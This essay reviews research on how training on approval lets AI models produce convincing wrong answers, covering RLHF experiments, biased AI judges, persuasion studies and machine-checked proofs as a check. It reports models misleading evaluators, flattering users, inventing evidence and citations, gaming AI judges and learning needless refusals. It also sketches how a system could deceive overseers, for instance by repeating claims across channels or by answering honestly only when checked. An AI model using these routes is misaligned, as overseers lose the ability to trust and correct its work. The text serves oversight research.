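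Reviewers know the field and employers eventually see whether the work gets done, but most chatbot users lack these advantages. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never learn that the answer was wrong, and general warnings may not make up for this. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining the risks of AI health advice lowered people's trust in it but did not make them more confident about when to rely on it.

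## Does training on approval reward convincing errors?

Developers use readers' judgments of AI answers to train models, so if raters approve some wrong answers because they look right, training may make those answers more common. This can happen in theory, and several experiments have produced this effect. But the best-known experiment had serious flaws, and it is unclear how large the effect is in current commercial models.

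### How a rater's error reaches the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of them, score highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers, or say which of two answers is better.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
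3. They adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

A rater's error enters at the first step, and the other two pass it on. Suppose that people compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one, and 60% of them prefer the wrong one. Reward models usually turn such preferences into scores with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

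If raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a correct one 60% of the time, the reward model has to score the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher to fit their choices. The reward model is trained only on which answer raters preferred, not on which was correct, so the third step, which trains the language model to get higher scores, makes polished wrong answers more common.

Random mistakes do much less damage than mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer. If raters sometimes press the wrong button, every preference moves towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between scores but doesn't reverse them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistency is often systematic rather than random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters may be more consistent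 when judging facts, though.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured one such bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user. They added a hint of a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

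On the remaining questions, true answers earned a higher reward. Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Agreement became more common on the questions where it earned a higher reward and less common on the others. Optimising for approval can therefore reduce or increase errors, depending on what the raters reward.

### Repeated drafts and training

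Errors can also get past a rater without any training. Suppose that a rater accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time, and a system offers up to five independent drafts, all wrong, until the rater accepts one. The rater rejects all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a wrong answer gets through with probability:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

This assumes that the verdicts are independent. If all five drafts contain the same mistake, a rater who spots it once will probably spot it every time, and the true figure will be closer to 30%.

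Training makes the system's first drafts more convincing, even on new questions that nobody rates, whereas repeated drafting leaves the first draft on the next question with the same 30% chance of fooling the rater. Luck also matters less in training. One of five drafts can get through because the rater happens to be careless, but training averages over thousands of ratings and mostly picks up rating errors that favour a recognisable kind of answer.

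Shapira and colleagues give a formula for what idealised RLHF does to each kind of answer:

new share ∝ old share × e^(β × reward)

β (beta) is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. For an invented example, suppose that raters approve 80% of right answers, 60% of polished wrong answers and 20% of plain wrong answers. The reward is the approval rate, and β is 4. The table compares a model that can find the right answer to some questions with a model that never can.

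| | Right | Wrong, polished | Wrong, plain | Share of all answers approved | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able model, before training | 40% | 15% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Able model, after training | 79% | 13% | 8% | 73% | 45% |
| Unable model, before training | 0% | 25% | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| Unable model, after training | 0% | 62% | 38% | 45% | 45% |

The effect of training on approval depends largely on whether a model can gain approval by giving correct answers. The false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 45% for both models, because polished answers make up more of the remaining errors. But the able model makes far fewer errors, so the number of wrong answers that raters approve falls from 18 to about 10 per 100 answers. For the unable model, that number rises from 30 to 45, with no offsetting improvement.

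### The founding experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing to people. They used two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One, based on Llama 2, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs for set programming problems.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with people's verdicts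 almost as closely (a correlation of 0.59) as people agreed with each other (0.63).

They then recruited new evaluators. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, and had ten minutes to run and assess each one. The answers they judged covered 250 questions for each task. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgments.

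| | Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. If it didn't change at all, the first two rows imply that evaluators approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong answers per 100, in column order. They approved about five fewer right answers in the first column and about as many as before in the other two. So the evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just readier to approve everything.

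Lack of effort does not explain this. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a more accurate reward, which a model earned only by choosing the correct answer or passing every test. With this reward, the models were correct more often, and their errors misled people far less. Evaluators often marked the reading model's answers "unsure", because the training had not rewarded good explanations. Flaws in the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seem to have made the errors convincing.

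### Flaws in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model could usually do no better than guess between the two answers. The code cut each passage so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The reading model could be right about half the time by guessing but, like the unable model in the table, it had little chance of earning more approval by finding more right answers.

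Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

This is strong evidence that the original set-up exaggerated the problem, but Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Errors can become more convincing even while accuracy improves, as they do for the able model in the table, so the remaining 28% of wrong answers might still have fooled people more than before.

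The programming result is less vulnerable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that developers with limited computing power commonly cut long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model was meant to imitate raters who have no time to check. The second point is reasonable, since real raters often can't check, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should be unable to read the passage. The experiment is best read as showing what training on approval can do when a model can't find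 the answer and the reward can't detect that.

### Newer experiments

Later researchers have found similar results with language models as judges, which are commonly used because they are cheaper than human raters. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using a model's verdicts as the reward instead of an answer key. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges not used in training also accepted wrong answers. A panel of models from three different families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

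Zhou prevented the models from reasoning at length, which kept their accuracy low and left room for a large gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy. That gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. At 20% accuracy it can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. At 95% accuracy it can't exceed 5 points.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the same pattern when a model trains on an AI judge's verdicts. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth steadily weakened. When a second model argued against the first during training, accuracy stayed at its peak, though it took longer to reach it. Without correct answers to check against, developers training without the second model would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop.

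Flawed judges can also teach a model to say too little. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when several AI judges share a doubt, a model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and combining the judges into a jury doesn't fix this.

None of these results shows how large the effect is in the strongest current models. Wen and colleagues used old, small models, and Zhou deliberately limited what the newer ones could do. Strong models get many more ordinary questions right, so they have fewer opportunities to make convincing errors on them. They have as many opportunities as ever on questions at the limit of their ability, which are also the questions raters find hardest to check.

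Training methods have changed too. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has an RLHF stage that uses no new human ratings. It uses an existing public reward model and subtracts points for length, a surface feature that reward models tend to favour. Any other bias in that reward model would carry over to each new model trained with it.

### Was ease of reading the cause?

Ease of reading explains little of what Wen and colleagues found. They examined the models' outputs and the evaluators' comments to learn why errors had become more convincing. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the inventions more persuasive after it. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

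Arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards it usually defended the same answer throughout. Of these features, consistency is the closest to fluency, since a coherent argument is easier to follow. But a contradiction is also a good reason to doubt an argument, so its absence may have misled evaluators by removing evidence of the mistake rather than by making the argument feel easier.

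In programming, the model's code became harder to read after RLHF. Its wrong programs had fewer separate, named parts and more complicated structures, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One program convinced people although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Before RLHF, the model had written a clearer program for the same problem that passed 58.3%, but the mistake in that program was easy to see.

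No one varied these features separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Flaws in the set-up could also have produced some of them. For example, a model that can't see a passage has to invent quotations from it, and a length limit favours dense code. Each feature got past the check that evaluators used. That doesn't require an intention to mislead, although a more capable system might exploit the same weaknesses deliberately.

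Training on approval could also reward fake citations, because citations make an answer look supported and few readers look them up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this with 900 questions on law, medicine and science. The preregistered study compared open models at several stages of post-training, the training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, and a request for a longer answer didn't account for the increase.

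Naboulsi also trained a simple model to judge answers by the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations, so a careless rater would reward the fabrication. But the study didn't change the reward during training, and models may instead invent sources because they have learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven".

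### Surface cues in automated judges

A language model's judgment of an answer can depend on how the answer looks, even though the model doesn't feel ease or difficulty as a person does. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23% right. Other models, and Qwen3-8B itself, then judged each answer twice, once on its own and once with the reasoning that led to it. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the published figures.

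| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence. The table clearly supports the first claim. The second is less certain, because the strong judges also rejected many more right answers. *d*′, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise for any of these four judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right more often mainly because they became stricter, which helps when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote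 the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept the answers.

To test fluency separately, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The statements cut Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18% when placed at the start, but only to 86% and 39% when placed at the end. This is closer to a direct test of fluency than most studies of people reading AI answers. But irrelevant facts also suggest that the writer was confused, so the judges may have reacted to the irrelevance rather than to rougher prose.

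The content of an explanation seems to matter more than its persuasive style. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers about images as well as text. An ordinary explanation made them reject wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often, and a deliberately persuasive one had almost the same effect (12.5 points). Judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had already called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the explanation was empty. Extra text alone therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

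Tone and length can still change a close decision. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that cues of confidence and wordiness changed how model judges ranked summaries, even when the summaries were identical. The judges' explanations changed too, so a reader who relied on them might not notice the bias. Judges were more consistent when, before choosing a winner, they had to write down evidence for each criterion and could not edit it. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), swapping the order of two options changed 30% to 66% of the choices that three older models made.

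Repetition, the most reliable of these cues in people, has no consistent effect on models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) told four small models to act as social media users and showed each one five short news feeds that all included the same statement. The models then rated that statement and three new ones for truth, importance, sentiment and interest.

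Each model responded differently. Repetition raised Gemma 3's ratings of truth specifically, as it does in people, but raised all of Qwen2.5's ratings. Llama 3.1 rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on other qualities, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. The instruction to act as a social media user may have encouraged the models to imitate people, so these results may not hold for a model asked to check facts. They do suggest that developers can't assume, without testing it, that an automated judge shares human biases or is free of them.

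## How could a system more capable than its overseers exploit these cues?

An overseer is a person or automated judge who decides whether to accept an AI system's output. Overseers sometimes have to judge work that they couldn't have produced themselves. If they judge it partly by how convincing it seems, a very capable system might get wrong answers past them by making those answers seem right. The argument has three premises:

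1. When an answer is costly to check, overseers rely partly on how easy it is to process.
2. A capable system can make an answer easy to process whether or not it is correct.
3. The system's training, or a goal of its own, favours answers that overseers accept.

If all three are true, overseers may accept more of the system's answers without those answers becoming more accurate.

### How well the premises hold

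There is little direct evidence that ease itself leads people to accept AI answers. But the argument applies equally to cues with better evidence behind them, such as length, a confident tone or a large number of reasons, which a system can also supply without being right.

People also struggle to tell a good AI adviser from a bad one when nobody gives them the answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. Some people had a reliable assistant, which always argued for the right answer, and others had an unreliable one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and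 the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

Language models can make a text read well without making it accurate. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) points out that a model may depart from a difficult source when it simplifies it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In their fourth study, 41% of the claims that Claude Opus 4.6 made in support of the theories were false, as were 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. All three models still raised belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale.

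On the third premise, Wen and colleagues and later researchers have shown that training on approval can favour convincing errors. There is less evidence about systems with goals of their own. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the worry that an AI system that can't yet act in the world by itself could convince people to act for it. But in the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for, so the results show what a model could do if it sought approval, not whether any model does.

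### Experiments on AI persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most effective of eight strategies was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

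When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Some changes to the models also made them more persuasive and less accurate. The table shows the effect of each change in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
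| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to invent information (Llama 3.1) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

In the first row, a second model predicted how far each draft would change the person's mind. Accuracy fell even though nobody asked for false claims. In the last row, the researchers asked for false claims, and the model became no more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to have been a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

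Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. This combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

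Models now persuade better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues beforehand. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When held to human length and speed, a model lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI.

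### Was it ease or the number of claims?

The number of claims explains these results better than ease of reading does. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. If ease of reading had mattered most, long replies full of facts should have done worse than short ones. Confident wording doesn't explain the models' advantage either, because they used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

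The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing, or people may treat the number of arguments as a rough sign of a strong case. Only the last is a shortcut like relying on ease, since a person could be impressed by 37 facts (the models' average) without weighing any of them.

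Holding the model to human speed changed the length, the delay and the number of claims all at once, so we can't separate their effects. Facts may not be essential to persuasion, because *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about events so recent that there was little evidence for it to cite.

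### Misleading people with and without intent

A system can exploit an overseer's habits without trying to, for example if training on approval rewards it for adding citations. To deceive deliberately, it must also represent the answer as wrong and choose words that will hide the error.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws a related distinction, measuring how often a model behaves manipulatively separately from how well that behaviour works. One can be high while the other is low. GPT-5.2 is presumably as capable of persuasion as its rivals, but when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations.

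Whether a system misleads by accident or on purpose matters mainly for the remedy. Errors that training produces by accident should appear wherever raters are careless, so carefully checking a sample of answers will reveal them. But a deceptive system might answer honestly whenever it expects a check. Overseers also may not be able to tell which kind of system they have. Jones and colleagues asked people who had dealt with the always-wrong assistant why it was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the participants rated honest error at 5.7 and an instruction to mislead at 5.9 as explanations.

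Unintentional errors are no easier to catch, since ordinary explanations misled automated judges about as much as deliberately persuasive ones did.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A large number of claims blurs this distinction, because people are free to inspect each one but may not have time. Checking 37 claims at three minutes each would take nearly two hours, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

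### Possible routes

The human experiments suggest several ways a system's output could gain acceptance without being right. The evidence for them varies widely.

*Wording.* Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they sounded sure or came with longer explanations.

A system could make a claim more convincing by repeating it through several channels. Repeated claims tend to seem truer, apparently even when reworded. An overseer might read the same claim in a report, in a summary of the report and in a second assistant's review of it. If one system wrote all three, the summary and review add no evidence, unlike the independent statements in the earlier Bayesian example. Using several channels might also avoid the suspicion that a single insistent source raises, but nobody has tested this with AI systems.

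As time passed, people solving puzzles in Ackerman's experiments settled for answers they were less sure of, so an overseer might approve something late in a long review that they would have questioned at the start.

*Guided discovery.* In experiments by Laukkonen and colleagues, an irrelevant "Aha!" moment made claims seem slightly truer, though the effect was apparently brief. By analogy, an explanation that lets readers work out the last step themselves might convince them more than one that states it.

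A system could exploit its overseers' existing beliefs by giving answers that agree with them. People find statements they already believe easier to read, and reward models sometimes prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though this doesn't show that flattery caused it. Tailoring arguments to the individual has had less effect than many people feared. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about a person's views, and sometimes their background, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average.

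### Are the effects too small to matter?

AI persuasion seems much weaker in everyday life than in experiments. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After a month of getting used to it, some voters received a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Over eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation about the policy moved another group's views by 0.36.

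The hidden arguments had little effect, partly because people rarely saw them. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, 40% of the people in that group never saw the policy mentioned. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

Persuasion also fades. In a follow-up to the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

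These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will quietly transform public opinion, but they are less reassuring about overseers. A voter can avoid the subject, but an overseer has to read what the system produces, so in that respect oversight is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks. It also doesn't help much that the effect fades if the company installs a program the day after the overseer approves it.

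Effects on factual judgments can also be larger than effects on political opinions. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant argued against each student's answer to the last question and changed it 79% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The researchers had picked a question that the student felt very unsure about, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. It is more relevant to oversight of work that the overseer can barely understand.

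### Time, warnings and trust

Overseers can take their time, unlike participants in most experiments. Slowing the exchange may help, since models were less persuasive when held to human length and speed. But people also need something to check the answer against. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people took longer when they read persuasive explanations, yet fewer of them outperformed the AI's predictions than when they read neutral explanations or none.

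Explicit signs that something is wrong work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a chatbot trying to change their beliefs. Those who saw on-screen notices about its manipulative tactics moved 3.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who saw none. Costello and colleagues had a model correct the false claims made in conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory. In the first study, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

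These remedies depend on a person or another system spotting the problem. Costello and colleagues could correct the false claims because a model could identify them, but a system far more capable than its overseers might make errors that neither they nor their tools can identify. It could also mislead without saying anything false. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The model still misled people through its selection of mostly true facts, which labelling each claim as true or false would not expose.

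The best reason to accept an answer without checking it is that the system is usually right. Someone who distrusted every answer from a reliable system would reject much good work. Track records are also useful evidence, as the students showed when they learned to rely less on an assistant that kept being wrong.

A track record covers only work that someone could check. If a system gets 300 checked answers right in a row, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. On questions that nobody can check, the rate might be higher because those questions are harder, because training rewarded answers that looked right, or because the system behaves differently when it can't be caught.

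Jones and colleagues came close to testing this. For some students, the assistant answered four questions in a row correctly, and they saw the correct answer each time. It then argued for a wrong answer to a fifth question that the student was unsure about, and persuaded 96% of them. When it had been right about only two of the four, it persuaded 71%. The groups had only 24 and 21 students, and the researchers arranged the sudden change in honesty. Still, trusting the assistant more after four correct answers was sensible, and it made the students easier to mislead on the fifth question.

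### Combined effects and weak points

Experiments usually test one cue at a time, but a real answer could be confident, detailed, familiar and agreeable at once. The combined effect might be larger than that of any single cue. The most persuasive combination in the 2025 experiments outperformed the average by 6.5 points, but nobody knows how cues such as repetition, insight and agreement combine. Their effects might overlap, or an answer that used all of them might arouse suspicion.

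Averages can also hide weak points. Suppose an overseer reviews equal amounts of work on ten subjects, and catches 90% of errors in nine of them but only 20% in the tenth. If errors are spread evenly, 17% get through overall. If training gradually removes the errors the overseer catches, the tenth subject's share of the remaining errors will rise from 10% to nearly half, even though the overseer hasn't become worse and the total number of errors may have fallen.

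People differ in how easily AI can persuade them. Costello and colleagues estimated that arguing for a theory rather than against it made a 17.5-point difference to belief among the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade, and a 39.1-point difference among the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. The small benefit of personalisation suggests that models can't yet make much use of such differences. But those models had only a short profile of each person, and a system that worked with one overseer for a year would have a record of every answer that person had accepted or rejected.

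Automated judges, too, differ in how they respond to plausible explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, such explanations made open-source judges reject wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became stricter. An automated judge is easier to probe for weaknesses than a human one, because a developer can run it millions of times during training.

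### A gap in the evidence

No experiment has tested whether a system far more capable than its overseers can use these cues to get wrong answers accepted. The AI models in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were more persuasive than experts, but they argued about policies, which have no known correct answers. Jones and colleagues used puzzles with an answer key, but a physics teacher could have checked the answers. Linch (2026) thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity (*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*).

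*Deception Chess*, an informal game in 2023, came closer in design. A player faced a computer opponent with help from three advisers, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. All three advisers were human, so the game did not test advice from a system far more capable than the player. A chess engine could provide such advice today, and the result of each game would show whether the player had trusted the right adviser.

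## Which checks do not depend on how an answer feels?

The result of a chess game doesn't depend on how convincing anyone's advice was. Some checks on AI answers partly share this advantage because they replace a reader's overall impression with a more reliable test, such as a program that verifies each step or an opponent who looks for mistakes. Each still relies on human judgment at some point, where a convincing but wrong answer could get through.

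### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a small program verifies each step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of proof that goes back about a hundred years to the mathematician David Hilbert. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, "A" and "A implies B".

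A program can check such a list without understanding it. It looks for the axiom or earlier lines that justify each line, and rejects the proof if any line lacks a justification. Confident wording, length and a feeling of insight can't affect the result. Many of the AI proofs of autumn 2026 came with versions in Lean, a language that has more elaborate rules than Hilbert's but works on the same principle.

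In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system running a non-public Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

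Aaronson believed the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which he and Ambainis had posed, before he understood it. He explained in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that other experts had already gone through and understood it.

A clear text is much weaker evidence. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Before studying it, Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", but the proof turned out to be wrong.

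A correct proof can also be hard to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean versions of several major proofs, including those of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, called the paper proving it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Anyone choosing between this paper and Keller and Klein's by ease of reading would have trusted the wrong one.

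A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long proof, but a proof checker such as Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether a research-level proof is correct without expert review. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October had complete Lean certificates. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper says is normal in frontier mathematics. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single wrong sign in one proof, on which the other two depended.

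### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person must still confirm that the statement expresses the intended claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so Lean would accept a very short proof, which would be valid but not about primes.

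When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's October release matched the original problems. Checking that they match is far less work than checking the proofs. For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person checking the translation has to read twelve formal statements rather than 249 pages. They also have to check the definitions those statements use.

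Ease of reading could still mislead people here. Someone who knows a theorem well might glance at the formal version and see what they expect, much as people overlook the wrong name in the question about Moses and the Ark. AI systems increasingly write the formal versions too, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes, so the same system may write both the proof and a mistaken definition.

People can also claim more than the checker verified. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many exist.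 The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof also covered less than the announcement had suggested.

Even a correctly stated theorem can be misunderstood. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which most researchers didn't expect to exist, and doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring numbers.

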